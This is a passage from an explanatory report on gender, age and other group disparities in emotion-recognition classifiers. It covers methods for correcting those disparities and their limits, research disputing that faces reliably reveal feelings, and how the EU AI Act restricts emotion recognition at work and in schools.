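This suits a one-off repair, such as using race labels to retrain a model and then deleting them, but is a poor fit for a race-specific threshold, because the system would need each person's race for as long as it ran. Estimating race from the face or voice would not solve the problem, since the Act separately prohibits most systems that infer an individual's race from biometric data. Gender thresholds face fewer obstacles.

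The Act classifies emotion recognition from faces and voices as high-risk. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and will generally apply to systems already on the market only after they are substantially modified. For AI systems outside the high-risk category, the new article permits but does not require bias correction.

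### Closed models

A customer who reaches a model only through a vendor's interface can reword the prompt or process the output. Herbert and colleagues tested rewording on Mistral-7B, an open model that they could also fine-tune for comparison. One prompt added "Disregard any gender bias you have." Another included two example captions that differed only in gender and had the same emotions. A third asked for step-by-step reasoning. The fine-tuning used 100 captions, each in both gender versions. The table gives the number of emotions each setup assigned to the same 1,000 captions with a woman or a man as the subject.

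| Version | Women | Men | Excess for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 3,008 | 2,920 | 3.0% |
| Instruction to disregard bias | 3,192 | 3,120 | 2.3% |
| Paired examples | 5,204 | 5,106 | 1.9% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 8,711 | 8,488 | 2.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 5,739 | 5,711 | 0.5% |

Herbert and colleagues conclude that a meaningful reduction in bias requires training. The totals are consistent with this but are weak evidence, because only one of 26 emotions differed significantly between genders under the original prompt, which left little bias to remove. The side effects are clearer, since asking for reasoning nearly tripled the number of emotions per caption. A customer who rewords a prompt for fairness should therefore recheck everything else.

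Processing the outputs looks more promising. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) uses a closed model's outputs as features for a small classifier that the customer trains. For emotions, the customer would ask the model two multiple-choice questions about each clip, one about the emotion and one about the speaker's gender, and record the probability of every answer. Combining these probabilities gives 14 numbers for seven emotions and two genders. The customer would then fit a fair classifier to those numbers, using a set of clips with known emotions and genders. Later clips need no gender label, because the model's prediction takes its place.

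They tested this with GPT-4o and three open models on five datasets, including one with 28 classes, though none involved emotions. It generally balanced accuracy and fairness better than leaving the outputs uncorrected. On an income-prediction task with fewer than about 1,000 labelled examples, it also beat training on the open models' internal features, which customers of a closed model can't see. Omitting the question about the group usually made the results worse, but in Europe that question would be hard to ask about race.

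The method relies on the model's probabilities, which some interfaces return only in part or not at all. When Xian and colleagues used GPT-4o, its interface returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely words, so they assigned a very low score to any answer not among them. Where an interface returns no probabilities, they suggest asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers, or asking the model to state its confidence. Asking ten times costs ten times as much and gives probabilities only in steps of 0.1, which are coarse for setting thresholds.

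A customer with access to a model's scores can still set thresholds to meet a bad target. Another method that McConvey and colleagues tried sets each group's threshold so that the model predicts success for about half of the group. The model then predicted success for 49% of women and 48% of men. But the share of successful students it correctly identified fell from 97% to 59% for women and from 93% to 64% for men, and the college would have had to offer support to about half its intake.

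Customers will also have to repeat the work. Pang and colleagues found that gender gaps in speech models depended heavily on the model and the language, so thresholds fitted to English calls may be wrong for German ones. They may also be wrong for English calls after the vendor updates the model, and a customer who has deleted the group labels will need to collect new ones to check them.

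## Transfer failures, untested subgroups and losses for other groups

Corrections made during training, like fitted thresholds, depend on the data used to make them. Upadhyay, Chien and Lee (2025), in *Is It Still Fair?*, trained emotion detectors on American English podcasts, corrected them for gender disparities and tested them on Taiwanese Mandarin podcasts.

### From English podcasts to Mandarin ones

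The English source data were 49,018 clips from MSP-Podcast, split almost evenly between men and women. The Mandarin target data were about 18,700 clips from BIIC-Podcast. The researchers built separate yes-or-no detectors for neutral, happy, angry and sad speech, using phonetic anchors, which relate two languages through the speech sounds they share. They then weighted the English clips so that gender no longer predicted emotion.

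The table gives the results for anger. Average recall is the mean of the share of angry clips and the share of other clips that the detector classified correctly, so guessing scores 50%.

| Version | DP gap, English | DP gap, Mandarin | Equalised-odds gap, English | Equalised-odds gap, Mandarin | Average recall, Mandarin men (%) | Average recall, Mandarin women (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
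| No fairness step | 0.380 | 0.534 | 0.384 | 0.459 | 58.0 | 71.8 |
| Reweighting, first set of results | 0.159 | 0.321 | 0.168 | 0.416 | 49.9 | 58.4 |
| Reweighting, second set of results | 0.111 | 0.363 | 0.203 | 0.423 | 53.0 | 45.4 |
| Combined adaptation | 0.107 | 0.260 | 0.195 | 0.287 | 68.2 | 70.1 |

After reweighting, the DP gap was 0.159 in English and 0.321 in Mandarin, and Upadhyay and colleagues conclude from this comparison that fairness did not carry over. Their figures from before reweighting support a different reading, because the Mandarin gap fell from 0.534, a drop of 0.213, which is almost as large as the drop in English (0.221). All eight Mandarin gaps, two for each emotion, were smaller after reweighting.

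The equalised-odds gap for anger fell by 0.216 in English but only 0.043 in Mandarin, which supports the researchers' interpretation. Average recall on Mandarin anger also dropped for both genders, to chance level for men. The DP gap may therefore have improved partly because the detector became worse at distinguishing angry clips from others.

The second set of results covers the same method and test data, but the Mandarin DP gap is 0.363 instead of 0.321, and the recall gap favours men instead of women. Upadhyay and colleagues do not explain the difference.

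Their own method, combined fairness adaptation, first trains the network to recognize emotions in the English clips. It then trains the network on batches that mix English and Mandarin, while an adversary tries to predict the speaker's gender from the network's features. Another loss pulls together clips of speakers of the same gender and pushes apart clips of different genders, to align men's and women's voices across the languages. The method needs gender labels for the Mandarin clips, but only during training. Compared with the uncorrected detector, it halved the Mandarin DP gap for anger, raised men's average recall by 10 points and lowered women's by less than two.

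It is less clear why this works, because the adversary is trained to hide gender while the added loss separates the genders. Removing that loss raised the Mandarin DP gap from 0.260 to 0.322. A classifier predicted gender from the anger features correctly only about 35% of the time, which the researchers take as a sign that the features are neutral. But guessing between two equal groups would be right half the time, and reversing this classifier's answers would make it right about 65% of the time, so the features still contain information about gender.

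Overall recall for Mandarin anger fell slightly, from 76.5% to 75.3%. Both figures are higher than the recall for either gender. This can happen when most angry clips come from one gender and the detector flags that gender's clips more often, because the bias then raises the overall score.

### Why a closed gap can reopen

A group's output rate depends on how common the emotion is in that group, so a DP gap can reopen even if the detector's TPR and FPR for each group stay the same. Suppose a developer closes the gap on data from one call centre, where 10% of women's clips and 20% of men's are angry. The corrected detector has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10 for women, and a TPR of 0.65 and an FPR of 0.05 for men, so it flags 17% of clips in each group. At a second call centre, 30% of women's clips and 10% of men's are angry. With the same TPRs and FPRs, the detector flags 31% of women's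 clips and 11% of men's.

TPRs and FPRs that are equal across groups stay equal when only the label rates change, but not when the kinds of clips within each label change. If women's non-angry clips at the new centre include more excited speech, the FPR for women may rise. Mandarin speakers may also express anger differently, and different raters labelled their clips. Lin and colleagues found large gender gaps for neutral and happy speech on BIIC-Podcast but small ones on MSP-Podcast. Weights calculated from the English clips do not reflect that pattern. Checking the repair requires a labelled sample from the new setting, with enough clips from each group.

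### Combined groups

A detector can pass separate tests for gender and age and still fail on one combination of the two. The table shows how many of 1,100 angry clips a detector finds.

| Group | Younger | Older | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 360 of 500 (72%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 385 of 550 (70%) |
| Men | 340 of 500 (68%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 385 of 550 (70%) |
| Both | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 770 of 1,100 (70%) |

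The detector has no TPR gap by gender or by age, but it misses half of the angry clips from older women and only a tenth of those from older men. It found 25 of the older women's clips, ten fewer than it would have found at the overall rate. Ten extra detections among younger women offset that shortfall in the gender figures, and ten among older men offset it in the age figures. Younger men are also ten detections short, but they have 500 clips, so their TPR is only two points below the overall rate.

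*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) calls this pattern "fairness gerrymandering". The best-known example of a combined gap comes from Buolamwini and Gebru's audit of three commercial gender classifiers. *Fairpriori* (2024) reports that they misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Emotion audits often take their group labels from gender classifiers like these, so an audit could count about a third of darker-skinned women as men.

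Studies of emotion recognition from faces have mostly combined gender with race. In Xu and colleagues' baseline on RAF-DB, the accuracy gap was wider across combined gender and race groups than across gender or race alone. Xu and colleagues and Rizvi and colleagues also report accuracy by age, but not by age and gender together, so their results would not reveal a problem specific to older women.

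*The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested three speech language models on 2,880 spoken interactions, using voice cloning to keep the words constant across six English accents and two gender presentations. Replies to Eastern European accents were less helpful, particularly when the voice sounded female. The study did not cover emotion recognition, but speech emotion classifiers receive the same accent and gender cues.

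Testing every combination of attributes soon leaves little data per group and makes chance gaps larger. Two genders, six racial groups and four age bands make 48 groups. With 100 clips of an emotion in each and a true TPR of 0.70 everywhere, the largest gap between groups would be about 20 points by chance. *CIFA* (2026) proposes a search for the worst-served combination of demographic and contextual attributes in face analysis. Any such search will find some group that looks badly served, so auditors should confirm the result on fresh data.

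### Groups that datasets do not record

Auditors cannot measure a gap for a group that the dataset does not label. IEMOCAP labels speakers only as male or female, as do most speech datasets, according to *Beyond the binary* (2024). Some platforms for recruiting paid participants also force a binary choice, which can affect who rates the clips.

*Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026) audited six English speech datasets suitable for fairness testing. Between 0% and 1.4% of speakers were listed as transgender or non-binary. Common Voice offered both options, but none of its 94,911 speakers had chosen either. Fair-Speech, a dataset made for measuring fairness, excluded non-binary participants because it had too few recordings of them.

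Even if this group made up 1.4% of a test set of 10,000 clips, and 14% of the clips were angry, there would be only about 20 angry clips from the group, and its TPR would have a standard error of about 10 points. Sheppard and colleagues cite a study in which every speech model did worse on speakers who gave their gender as "other", though there were only 8 to 86 of them per language. Some corrections also leave out non-binary callers because they set one threshold for women and one for men.

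Collecting more labelled recordings is also risky because someone could use them to build software that identifies queer people by voice. Applicants for MAGES, a small corpus of gender-expansive speakers, must discuss their intended use with its creators before receiving it.

Disability can matter even more for a face classifier. *Towards Facial Gesture Recognition in Photographs of Patients with Facial Palsy* describes an experiment in which 45 people with facial paralysis showed six emotions. Before training on photographs of such patients, accuracy was 23.9%, compared with about 17% for guessing. After training, it was 66.6%, ranging from 72.2% for mild paralysis to 61.7% for severe. With so few patients, the gain could be misleading if the same people appeared in the training and test photographs. For speech, Sheppard and colleagues cite evidence that models associate disabled speakers'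 voices with negative emotions.

Autistic and non-autistic people may express the same emotion with different facial movements. In *Mismatching Expressions*, Keating, Sowden‐Carvalho and colleagues (2026) used motion capture to record 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults posing anger, happiness and sadness. They transferred the movements to a standard face to reduce the effect of differences in face shape. Autistic participants relied more on the mouth and less on the eyebrows to show anger, and their smiles were smaller and did not reach the eyes.

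These differences also cast doubt on action units as reference labels. The usual rules include raised cheeks for happiness and a lowered brow for anger. If the posed expressions resemble everyday ones, these rules would miss some autistic people's happiness and anger, and the reference labels would contain the same errors as the classifier's predictions.

*Late Fusion Model for Emotion Recognition from Facial Expressions and Biosignals* cites much lower accuracy for face classifiers on autistic children than on adult datasets, but this comparison does not separate the effect of autism from that of age. Ellenberg and Krug (2025), in *Improving Inclusivity for Emotion Recognition Based on Face Tracking*, call for more neurodiverse people in the training data. They also suggest letting users calibrate the system to their own expressions and correct its mistakes, neither of which requires a group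 label.

Studies that recruit neglected groups are often too small to rule out a gap. Borre, Wold and colleagues (2025), in *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?*, found no significant difference between 12 teenagers and 12 adults aged 55 or over who acted emotions in Danish and English. With 12 people per group, a standard test is likely to detect only a very large difference, of about 1.2 standard deviations.

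### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that developers can rarely justify levelling down that helps nobody. Their example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developer can reclassify Black patients with uncertain predictions as high risk, which finds more cancers but leads to some unnecessary checks. Eventually, reclassifying more of them would reduce accuracy too much, and a gap remains. The developer can still close it by reclassifying some white patients as low risk, but this finds no more cancers among Black patients and leaves some white patients undiagnosed.

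Most fairness measures permit levelling down because they limit the difference between groups, not how poorly the classifier may perform for each. Developers usually pick the most accurate model that meets the criterion, and the way to meet it that loses the least accuracy is to change predictions for uncertain cases in both groups. The call centre's randomised correction came close to pure levelling down.

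Mittelstadt and colleagues also object to what such a correction expresses. They cite Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its public swimming pools instead of desegregating them. This made access equal, since neither Black nor white residents had public pools, but the closure still showed the city's contempt for its Black residents.

In large neural networks, fairness methods can reduce accuracy even for the worse-served group. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus et al., 2022) compared published fairness methods, including oversampling, adversarial training and gap penalties, with unmodified networks on CelebA. Averaged over 13 labels, every existing method lowered accuracy for the worse-served gender.

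They trace this to memorisation, which also made group DRO fail. A network that has memorised its training images makes almost no training errors, so a fairness penalty has almost nothing to correct. The gap on new images depends on how well the network generalises to each group, and anything that makes the network worse for everyone can narrow that gap.

With 10,000 training images, adding new faces made by blending similar ones inside an image generator did raise accuracy for the worse-served gender, from 85.7% to 85.9%. The gain is tiny, but the TPR gap widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so a developer who chose by the gap would have rejected the better model. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging models by accuracy on the worst-served group, but note that their argument may not hold when a dataset keeps several disagreeing labels per image, as emotion datasets with distributional labels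 do.

In emotion studies, attempts to reduce group disparities have both worsened and improved performance. About half of the reduction in MobileNetV3's age gap came from lower scores for adults, and reweighting lowered average recall on Mandarin anger for both genders. But combined adaptation narrowed the gender gap mainly by improving results for men.

As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints. Every group must reach a set level, and the developer may lower one group's rate only if necessary to raise another's. With a minimum TPR of 0.75, the call centre would lower the women's threshold until the detector found 75 of the 100 angry women, and leave the men's TPR at 0.80, so a five-point gap would remain. This approach typically reduces overall accuracy more than strict equality does for the same size of gap. Flagging everyone would also meet any minimum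 TPR, so an anger detector needs a limit on false alerts too.

### When a loss may be justified

Sometimes the better-served group loses an advantage that it should not have had. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this argument when resources are limited. Their example is college sport, where men's teams have historically received far more money. A college that cannot afford to fund every team at that level may reasonably cut the men's budget. A crisis line faces a similar choice if it can return 100 calls a day and its classifier gives 60 of them to men although women are equally distressed. It can return ten more calls to women only by returning ten fewer to men.

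They think the argument rarely fits classifiers, because detecting one person's cancer does not stop the system detecting another's. The models also have no information about how many places are available. The crisis line's managers do, so they could argue for a particular loss.

The advantage may also be partly an illusion. Suppose an anger detector treats a male voice as evidence of anger. It finds 160 of 200 angry men and wrongly flags 80 of 800 other men. After training removes the shortcut, it finds 140 of the angry men and wrongly flags 40 of the others. Men's TPR has fallen from 0.80 to 0.70, which looks like levelling down. But if a flag summons a security guard, 40 fewer men face one without cause, whereas if it brings faster help, 20 fewer angry men get it. Developers therefore need to report each group's TPR and FPR before and after the repair, because the gaps alone do not show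 who gained or lost.

### Results that change from run to run

Some of these gains and losses may be chance. Networks usually process their training data in a random order, so two runs of the same method can produce different gaps. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained small networks 50 times on each of three tasks, including recognising smiles in CelebA. In their main experiment, which predicted income, F1 was fairly stable across runs, but the average of the TPR and FPR gaps between men and women varied widely.

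The order of the training data was the main cause of the variation in gaps between runs. When runs used the same order but different starting weights, their gaps on the smile task rose and fell together during training, with a correlation of 0.92. With the same starting weights but different orders, the correlation was 0.01. In the income data, predictions changed most often for high-earning women, the rarest combination of gender and label. One more pass through the data in a balanced order narrowed the gap about as much as published fairness methods did.

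Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found similar instability in speech recognition. They adapted a speech language model with several seeds and several levels of audio compression, then measured the gap in transcription errors between ethnic groups, divided by the overall error rate. The seed explained 85.3% of the variation in this gap and compression 8.3%, though compression mattered much more for the gender and age gaps. They calculate that two systems trained once each must differ by more than 0.30 to exceed the variation between seeds, but this figure is rough because it comes from six runs.

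The six runs had error rates within 0.04 points of each other on held-out recordings similar to the training data, but their rates differed by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice. A developer who tested only on recordings similar to the training data would not have seen this difference.

Emotion studies may have the same problem. Pang and colleagues report results from one seed for ERM-MinMaxGAP. Upadhyay and colleagues averaged ten runs, but their two sets of reweighting results show English DP gaps for sadness of 0.277 and 0.154. Lian and Celiktutan's permutation test would not reveal this variation, because it shuffles group labels within one trained model's results.

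Post-hoc correction gives more consistent results because the underlying model stays fixed. When McConvey and colleagues ran one of their corrections with 20 seeds, it changed 706 predictions every time in the comparison of domestic and international students.

The choice of test items adds more variation. Suppose a dataset has 20 fearful faces from one group, of which a classifier recognises 14, and five of the 20 go into the test set. Over all possible splits, the measured TPR averages 0.70 but has a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. In Gao and colleagues' study of older faces, the test set had no images of people over 64 for most emotions.

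The choice of metric can also determine which method performs best. On Mandarin anger, combined adaptation had almost the same DP gap with phonetic anchors (0.260) as without them (0.256), but its equalised-odds gap was larger with them (0.287) than without (0.205). Ginjala and colleagues fixed their main metric before seeing any results, so the results could not influence that choice.

Repeating the training takes little compute for emotion classifiers that train only a few layers on top of a frozen encoder. For larger models, Ganesh and colleagues suggest using a single run and measuring the gap after each pass through the data once accuracy has settled. In their experiments, the gaps from 200 passes in one run had nearly the same distribution as those from 200 separate runs.

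## What equal error rates leave unresolved

Suppose the call centre's anger detector passes every test so far. Its TPR and FPR are the same for women and men in every age band across 20 training runs, and the raters who labelled the test clips treated all groups alike. The detector may still fail to measure anger, and the centre may have no good reason to measure it.

### How often angry people scowl

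*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence for the "common view" that each emotion has a facial expression that reveals it. A scowl reveals anger only if people usually scowl when they are angry (reliability) and rarely scowl when they are not (specificity), across situations and cultures.

The review found weak reliability. In a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, people made the predicted face in an average of 19% of emotional episodes, ranging from 15% to 25% by emotion. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, Barrett says that angry people scowl about 25% of the time. A Scientific American article gives about 35%, including partial scowls. Specificity is largely unknown because most studies do not report how often people make the face without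 feeling the emotion.

Suppose 1,000 people are on video calls and 100 of them are angry. If 25 of the angry people scowl, and 45 of the other 900 scowl because they are concentrating, a perfect scowl detector flags 70 people, of whom 25 are angry, and misses the other 75 angry people. If these rates are the same for women and men, the detector satisfies equalised odds and has no DP gap, but 64% of its alerts are for people who are not angry.

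People's facial expressions can depend more on the situation than on what they feel. Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other raised both their cheeks and their lip corners, the movements that action-unit audits treat as a sign of happiness. All eight in the first study did so while interacting with someone. The meaning people see in an expression also varies by culture. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpret the wide-eyed, gasping face, commonly thought to express fear, as a threat.

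People match the predicted expressions much more closely when they pose, and many of the faces used to train classifiers are posed. Even professional actors' expressions vary when they are given a detailed scene. The 2021 study *Professional actors demonstrate variability* tested photographs of actors responding to written scenarios and found moderately reliable and specific expressions for only three of 13 emotions: fear, happiness and surprise.

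### Researchers who find more regularity

Much of the dispute is about how to interpret the same numbers. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) updated the meta-analysis that Barrett and colleagues had used. It found that the average co-occurrence of emotion and predicted face was 0.13 for full expressions and 0.23 with partial ones included, and that the strength of the feeling correlated with the strength of the expression at 0.30. It concluded that the six basic emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted faces. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), reaches the opposite conclusion from the same data, because the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology. It also argues that a wider choice of studies would have made the association larger.

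An effect can be large by the standards of social psychology and still be a poor basis for judging one person. If feeling and expression both follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.30, someone who measured the expression perfectly could correctly guess whether a person felt angrier than average about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Durán and Fernández-Dols therefore have the stronger argument when a classifier labels individuals.

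*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020) is the largest study in favour of regularity in facial expression. It used neural networks to find 16 kinds of expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries and recorded the contexts in which each occurred, such as weddings and sporting competitions. About 70% of the links between expression and context were common to 12 world regions. This is good evidence that people use their faces in similar ways around the world, but weaker evidence about what they feel, because the networks learned from raters' descriptions of faces and nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt.

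In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) did ask people what they felt. They collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos, along with the emotions those people reported. One person's face predicted the average reported feeling with a correlation of 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. For faces averaged over many viewers, the estimated correlations were 0.70 and 0.80. A film studio could therefore learn a lot from the faces of a test audience, but an interviewer would learn little from one applicant's face. The correlations may also be inflated, because the researchers told participants to use their faces expressively.

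The same study shows how a gap between groups can arise even when expressions have the same meaning. Japanese participants showed joy and disgust much less intensely than Americans and Europeans, and a model trained in one country predicted feelings less well in the other until the researchers rescaled intensity within each country. If angry people scowl 30% of the time in one group and 15% in another, a perfect scowl detector will agree with raters equally well in both groups but find half as large a share of the angry people in the second.

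In *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies and concluded that people produce largely the same expressions across cultures, with some differences. This does not settle how reliably expressions reveal emotion, because it could be true even if people everywhere scowled in only a quarter of their angry moments. One of the differences bears directly on job interviews. In an early experiment, Japanese participants hid their negative reactions behind smiles when a high-status experimenter was in the room, while Americans did not change their expressions.

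The link between expression and feeling also varies by emotion. In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, self-rated joy correlated strongly with positive facial expressions in both sexes, but self-rated sadness did not correlate with negative ones in either. A mental-health tool needs to detect sadness, and it would do so poorly from those faces even if its error rates were the same for women and men.

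### Onlookers' descriptions and felt emotions

Showing that an onlooker would call a face angry takes different evidence from showing that the person feels angry. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, criticise psychologists for confusing the two claims. An experiment with posed faces can show how people respond to a face's appearance, but not whether they read the person's feelings correctly, because the person posing had no relevant feeling to read. The same limit applies to most tests of emotion classifiers.

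| Evaluation | What it shows about onlookers' descriptions | What it shows about feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against raters' labels | How often the model agrees with people like those raters | Nothing directly |
| Equal TPR and FPR against raters' labels | Whether the model agrees with raters equally often in each group | Nothing directly |
| Tests on acted speech or posed faces | Whether the model recognises what the actor meant to convey | Nothing, unless the actor felt it |
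| Counterfactual consistency | Whether the output depends on the person's apparent group | Nothing |
| Action units | Whether people who make the same movements get the same label | Nothing without a link from movement to feeling |
| Agreement with people's own reports | Little | How often the model is right, as far as people report accurately |

Two papers from May 2026 suggest how much a model's output can differ from the emotions people report. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), a vision-language model described the emotions of people working with a robot. Its descriptions had an average similarity of 0.860 to onlookers' labels in one study and 0.693 to people's own reports in another. Part of the drop may be because participants reported their emotions only after the robot had finished handing them an object. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational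 agents* (2026), a facial classifier matched users' reports 23.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Of the eight people who said they were paying attention, it labelled five as disgusted.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that readers replace "accuracy" with "agreement" when a study compares judgments of faces. In fairness research, "equally accurate for women and men" would become "agrees with raters equally often about women and men".

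### Monitoring people without a good reason

Improving a classifier would not address the objection that some organisations should not monitor emotions at all. An employer who could reliably detect irritation in workers' faces would take away their ability to hide it, and higher accuracy would make this worse. The same is true of a school that scores pupils' boredom. In 2022 the campaign group Fight for the Future asked Zoom to stop developing emotion-tracking software, calling it "invasive", according to TechRadar's *Microsoft doesn't want AI recognizing your emotions anymore*.

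Error rates also don't reflect how often each person is scanned. Suppose police cameras flag angry faces with an FPR of 5% for every group, but people in one group pass a camera ten times a month and people in another pass one once. If errors are independent, someone in the first group has a 40% chance of at least one false alert each month, compared with 5% in the second. The detector satisfies equalised odds, but the burden still falls mostly on the first group. Security agencies have been interested in such signals for years; Barrett and colleagues report that the FBI and the US Transportation Security Administration trained agents to look for supposed expressions of emotion to identify terrorists.

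A fairness audit can give such a system unwarranted credibility. *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021), Google's account of the study of 6 million videos, reports that the model performed consistently across demographic groups and concludes that it is "not measurably biased". The check used the same kind of onlookers' labels as the training data. That was reasonable for research on expressions, but a company selling interview software could cite a similar result as if it showed that the software reads applicants' feelings fairly.

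Auditors can reduce this risk by stating which claim they tested, whom the system monitors and what happens to people it flags. They can also decline to audit a use they think should not exist. But if they decline and the system goes ahead anyway, nobody may discover that it flags one group twice as often as another.

### Uses where closing the gap matters

Some uses need only a description of how a face looks to an onlooker. A blind person who asks an app what a friend's face looks like wants to know what a sighted companion would see. An app that describes smiling white friends correctly but smiling Black friends as sad is clearly harmful, and a better-balanced training set is a sensible remedy. Pain assessment is a stronger case for repair because some patients cannot describe their pain. A detector that works on younger faces but misses pain in older ones would fail people who depend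 on it. The detector would need testing against clinical evidence of pain as well as onlookers' labels.

Driver safety is a widely accepted purpose, but emotion may be the wrong thing to measure. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) tested a recent facial classifier on the experiment's most critical situation, in which a pedestrian crossed in front of a car with a dynamic driving style. The classifier's output was mostly neutral. The researchers checked the videos and concluded that it had not missed any visible reactions. Because the passengers' faces did not show that they felt unsafe, equalising the classifier's errors across groups would not have helped to detect it.

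The same experiment did have a problem that fairness work could address. The researchers excluded some participants because the software could not reliably detect their expressions, for reasons that included glasses, looking down and skin tone. A system with that weakness that detects tired drivers by their eyelids would give drivers with some skin tones less protection, so its developer would have good reason to collect more faces and compare detection rates by group.

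### Microsoft's withdrawal

Microsoft said in a description of its emotion-detection service, quoted by Barrett and colleagues in 2019, that emotions are "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". In June 2022 it announced that it would remove emotion inference from its Face API, one of the services that Rhue had audited in 2018. New customers lost access to the feature on 21 June, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using it. The company cited three concerns that equal error rates would not resolve: privacy, the lack of an agreed definition of emotions, and the inability to generalise the link between facial expression and emotional state across uses, regions and demographic groups.

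Microsoft kept the capability for controlled accessibility uses, such as its Seeing AI app. The Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* points out that the retirement covered just the Azure Face services, and that Microsoft promised only careful analysis of other systems that claim to infer emotions. Microsoft also removed gender and age estimates from the API. This limits misuse, but auditors often rely on similar software when a dataset has no group labels.

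### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 (Marassi, 2025, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*). The Act's preamble gives reasons close to those of Barrett and colleagues: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. It also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education. An employer therefore cannot avoid the ban by showing that a classifier has no TPR gap.

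On 4 February 2025, the European Commission approved the draft of its non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*. Two summaries, CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* and HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, give examples of which practices are prohibited and which are not.

| Use | Position under the ban |
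|---|---|
| Reading applicants' faces or voices during recruitment | Banned |
| Monitoring employees' emotions during probation | Banned |
| Inferring emotions during admission tests for students | Banned |
| Inferring emotions from written text alone | Outside the ban |
| A call centre tracking its customers' emotions by voice | Outside the ban |
| Emotion detection in an online language course | Outside the ban |
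| Detecting pain or fatigue, for example in pilots | Outside the ban |
| Emotion detection at work for medical or safety reasons | Exempt |

The ban depends on where a system is used and what type of data it analyses, so it does not cover some doubtful uses. Under the ban, a call centre may score its customers' anger but not its agents', although both voices are on the same recording. An employer could also run a text classifier on staff messages without breaching the ban, even if the classifier had the much higher rate of false anger alerts on AAVE that Dorn and colleagues found. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a system outside the ban may still be unlawful under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law.

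Emotion recognition from faces and voices that is not banned falls under the Act's high-risk rules. These rules, now postponed to December 2027, will require developers to examine their training data for bias, among other duties. Parliament approved the postponement on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a later date, 2 August 2028, for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

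Article 50 separately requires organisations that use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) says that the article's transparency rules apply to newer systems from 2 August 2026, and that older ones had a grace period until 2 December. In December 2026, a European call centre that scores its customers' anger therefore has to tell them, but the Act does not yet require the system's developer to check the training data for bias.
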